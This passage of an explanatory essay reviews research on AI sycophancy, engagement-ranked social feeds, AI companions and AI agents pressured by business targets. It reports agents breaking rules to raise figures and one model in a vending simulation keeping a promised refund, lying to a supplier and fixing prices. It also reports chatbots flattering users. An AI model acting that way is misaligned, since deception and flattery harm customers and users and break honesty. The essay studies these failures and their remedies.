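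The largest test of actual decisions had a more encouraging result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to share with a stranger and how a share price would move. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

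The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the person's first leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting with it than they did without a chat. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push people further towards their first leaning. Where a decision had a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The likely reason is that the chatbot still raised facts and objections that people had overlooked.

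The two sets of results are compatible because they compare sycophantic advice with different things. Cheng and colleagues compared it with franker advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares it with no advice. Sycophantic advice can be better than none and still be worse than franker advice. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, most of its moderating effect disappeared, but the people it advised still did not make more extreme choices than people who decided alone.

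How much a chatbot can correct you also depends on the subject. It has information about share prices that it can add even if its reply is polite about your hunch. But your account is its only information about your quarrel with your sister, so it has fewer facts to correct you with.

### Whether people want to be flattered

Training an AI on people's approval can't be relied on to remove flattery, because people often like it. In the quarrel experiments, they rated the sycophantic AI's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, the preprint of the *Science* article). Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their AI styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent said they would like to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third that an even split would have given it. People who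 chose it tended to say it understood them best, whereas those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this preference. People rated their extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that existing models may already be about as validating as users want. If so, training on approval would make a model that validating, but not much more so. But the level people like best could still be high enough to keep them from apologising when they should.

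### Feeds that rank by engagement

Social media companies have long used engagement as a proxy for what people want. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of behaviour, including whether a user would reply to a post, share it or linger on it for two minutes. The company's experiments showed that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed. But someone may linger on a post because it makes her angry, and wish afterwards that she hadn't seen it.

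In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

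The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what people wanted from the site as a whole, but a bad one for what they wanted to read about politics.

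Milli and colleagues also worked out what each person would have seen if the site had ranked the same 20 or so posts by that person's stated wishes. These feeds contained less anger and hostility, almost entirely because they dropped posts by the other political side, including its attacks on the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want removes some of the bias that comes from counting their clicks, but many of them want to hear from people who agree with them.

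A later trial found that moving away from engagement ranking can make users slightly less happy. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned them to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. The trial ran for up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election.

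| Outcome | Average effect of the five alternatives |
|---|---|
| Gap in warmth towards own party and the other (100-point scale) | 1.5 points smaller |
| Index of users' experiences on the sites | 0.038 standard deviations worse |
| Time on Facebook | 0.37 minutes a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 0.20 minutes a day less |
| Time on X | 0.32 minutes a day more |

The researchers' rearranged feed, designed to calm people down, slightly increased time on X, the company's own measure. This is evidence against the view that platforms have already found the feed that keeps people longest. Most of the worse experiences came from two of the alternatives, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The trial found no effect on well-being. The effects it did find were small, perhaps partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people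 read their feeds on phones. None of the five alternatives ranked posts by users' stated wishes, so the trial does not contradict the audit of Twitter.

Switching off an algorithmic feed may also fail to undo its effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned X users to either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used the site more and moved towards more conservative opinions. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. This may be because people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and those accounts then appear in either feed. Milli and colleagues mention this possibility as a limitation of their own study.

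Chatbots can also engage people as companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Nobody was assigned to use a companion, so those who kept using one may have been people whose social lives were already getting worse.

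Experiments in which people stop using AI avoid some of this problem. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found that loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the time people normally spent with AI each day made no difference. A company that looked only at minutes of use therefore could not identify the people who gained most from a break.

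### Agents told to hit a business figure

A firm can also give an AI agent a number to raise and let it decide how. In December 2025 Miles Li and colleagues published a benchmark with 40 simulated work tasks, each tied to a performance figure that an agent could improve by breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one version of each task, the instructions told the agent to achieve the result, which tested obedience. In the other, they only pressured the agent to improve the figure, and it had to come up with the violation itself.

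The 12 models tested broke the rules in 1.3 to 71.4 per cent of cases, and nine of them did so in 30 to 50 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable models in the test, had the highest rate, so capability did not guarantee good conduct. When asked separately to judge what the agents had done, the models often recognised it as unethical. These rates may not apply to models released since.

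Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has them run a virtual vending machine for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500 and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In February 2026 the company reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. Along the way it promised a customer a refund but kept the money, and it falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In a version with several competing machines, it organised a price-fixing agreement.

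In 2025, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford studied what happens when models are trained to compete for an audience. They had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences played by an AI model, then trained the two models on what the audiences had preferred. The table shows the results they highlight.

| Task | Gain on the target | What rose with it |
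|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election messages | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The largest figure, a rise of nearly 190 per cent in disinformation, may be small in absolute terms, since an increase from 2 per cent of posts to just under 6 would produce it. But misconduct rose faster than success in all three tasks, even though the models had instructions to stick to the truth.

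These rates are not reliable forecasts for real firms. A simulated customer who never gets her refund can't dispute the charge, warn her friends or write to a regulator, so dishonesty has milder consequences for the agent than for a real shop. "Whatever it takes" is also an unusually broad instruction. Andon Labs saw signs that Claude had recognised it was in a simulation, and an agent that treats the exercise as a game might bluff more freely than it would with real people.

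In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an earlier Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and it failed in nearly the opposite way to the models in the simulations. It was supposed to make a profit, but it seems to have put pleasing customers first. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. That model was much weaker, so its behaviour doesn't show how a newer one would run a real shop. The simulations do show that some models will deceive people to improve a business figure without anyone asking them to, which is enough reason for a firm to check for this before it gives an agent access to customers' money.

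### How this compares with staff under quotas

Wells Fargo judged its branch staff by how many accounts they opened, so they opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The vending agent kept a customer's refund because its instructions defined success as making money. In both cases, the quickest way to raise the number was at the customer's expense.

Agents face very different pressure, though. Branch staff could lose their jobs if they missed their quotas, and many people would bend a rule to keep paying the rent. An agent has no wages or job to protect, so fear, greed and hardship, which explain much of the misconduct at the bank, don't explain an agent's misconduct. A sentence in its instructions can be enough to cause it.

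An AI agent also has no goodwill towards its employer, so a firm can give it a strict target without the hidden loss of goodwill that the target might cause among willing staff.

An agent does have the values that its developer trained into it, such as honesty and respect for rules, but a target can override these. The benchmark gives the clearest evidence, because the same models that broke the rules could often identify doing so as wrong. They therefore seem not to have confused the measure with the goal. All 12 models faced the same tasks and figures, yet one broke the rules about 50 times as often as another. So the target is only part of the cause, and the choice of model may matter at least as much. Before deploying a model, a firm can test it on thousands of tasks where breaking the rules would help meet the target, which it could hardly do with a bank clerk.

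### What the remedies have achieved

Companies that worry about short-term signals can look for better indicators of long-term results. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that asking users about individual posts, and using the answers in the ranking, can bring more users back. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites studies in which questionnaires matched people's preferences better than their behaviour did. But few users answer questionnaires, so platforms have far more clicks than answers to learn from.

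Some kinds of engagement predict regular use better than others. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examined what people did just before they changed from rare to regular users of a platform for saving and sharing images. Several shallow signals, including clicks, seemed to predict the change. After adjusting for each person's usual rate of engagement per image seen, those signals were associated with a lower chance of becoming a regular user, while saving an image was still associated with a higher one. These are correlations, and regular use is still a proxy, since a lonely person who talks to an AI companion every night for a year would count as a success whether or not the conversations helped them.

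Written constraints have not worked well so far. El and Zou instructed their models to be truthful, but deception still rose as the models learned to win. A firm would do better to take the choice away from the agent. For example, if the payment system automatically sends a refund as soon as the agent promises one, the agent can't withhold the money, whatever target it has been given.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated perfectly logical users whose false beliefs grew stronger as a chatbot agreed with them. This happened much less often to users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but it still happened to some. Real people reason less well than the simulated users, so a warning may help them less.

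Testing separately for sycophancy looks more promising, because people can recognise it when asked to. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters scored a highly sycophantic chatbot 2.3 standard deviations above a less sycophantic one, which is a very large difference. A developer could run such a test before each release, as OpenAI said it would. It is too early to say whether this has changed the market. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time, but the average model was still about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment.

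A sycophancy score would become a target too, and developers could lower it most easily by making their models sound less gushing. The scale has separate parts for excitement, obsequiousness and uncritical agreement. Developers should give the most weight to uncritical agreement, because in the quarrel experiments a cooler tone did not reduce the harm if the AI still took the user's side.
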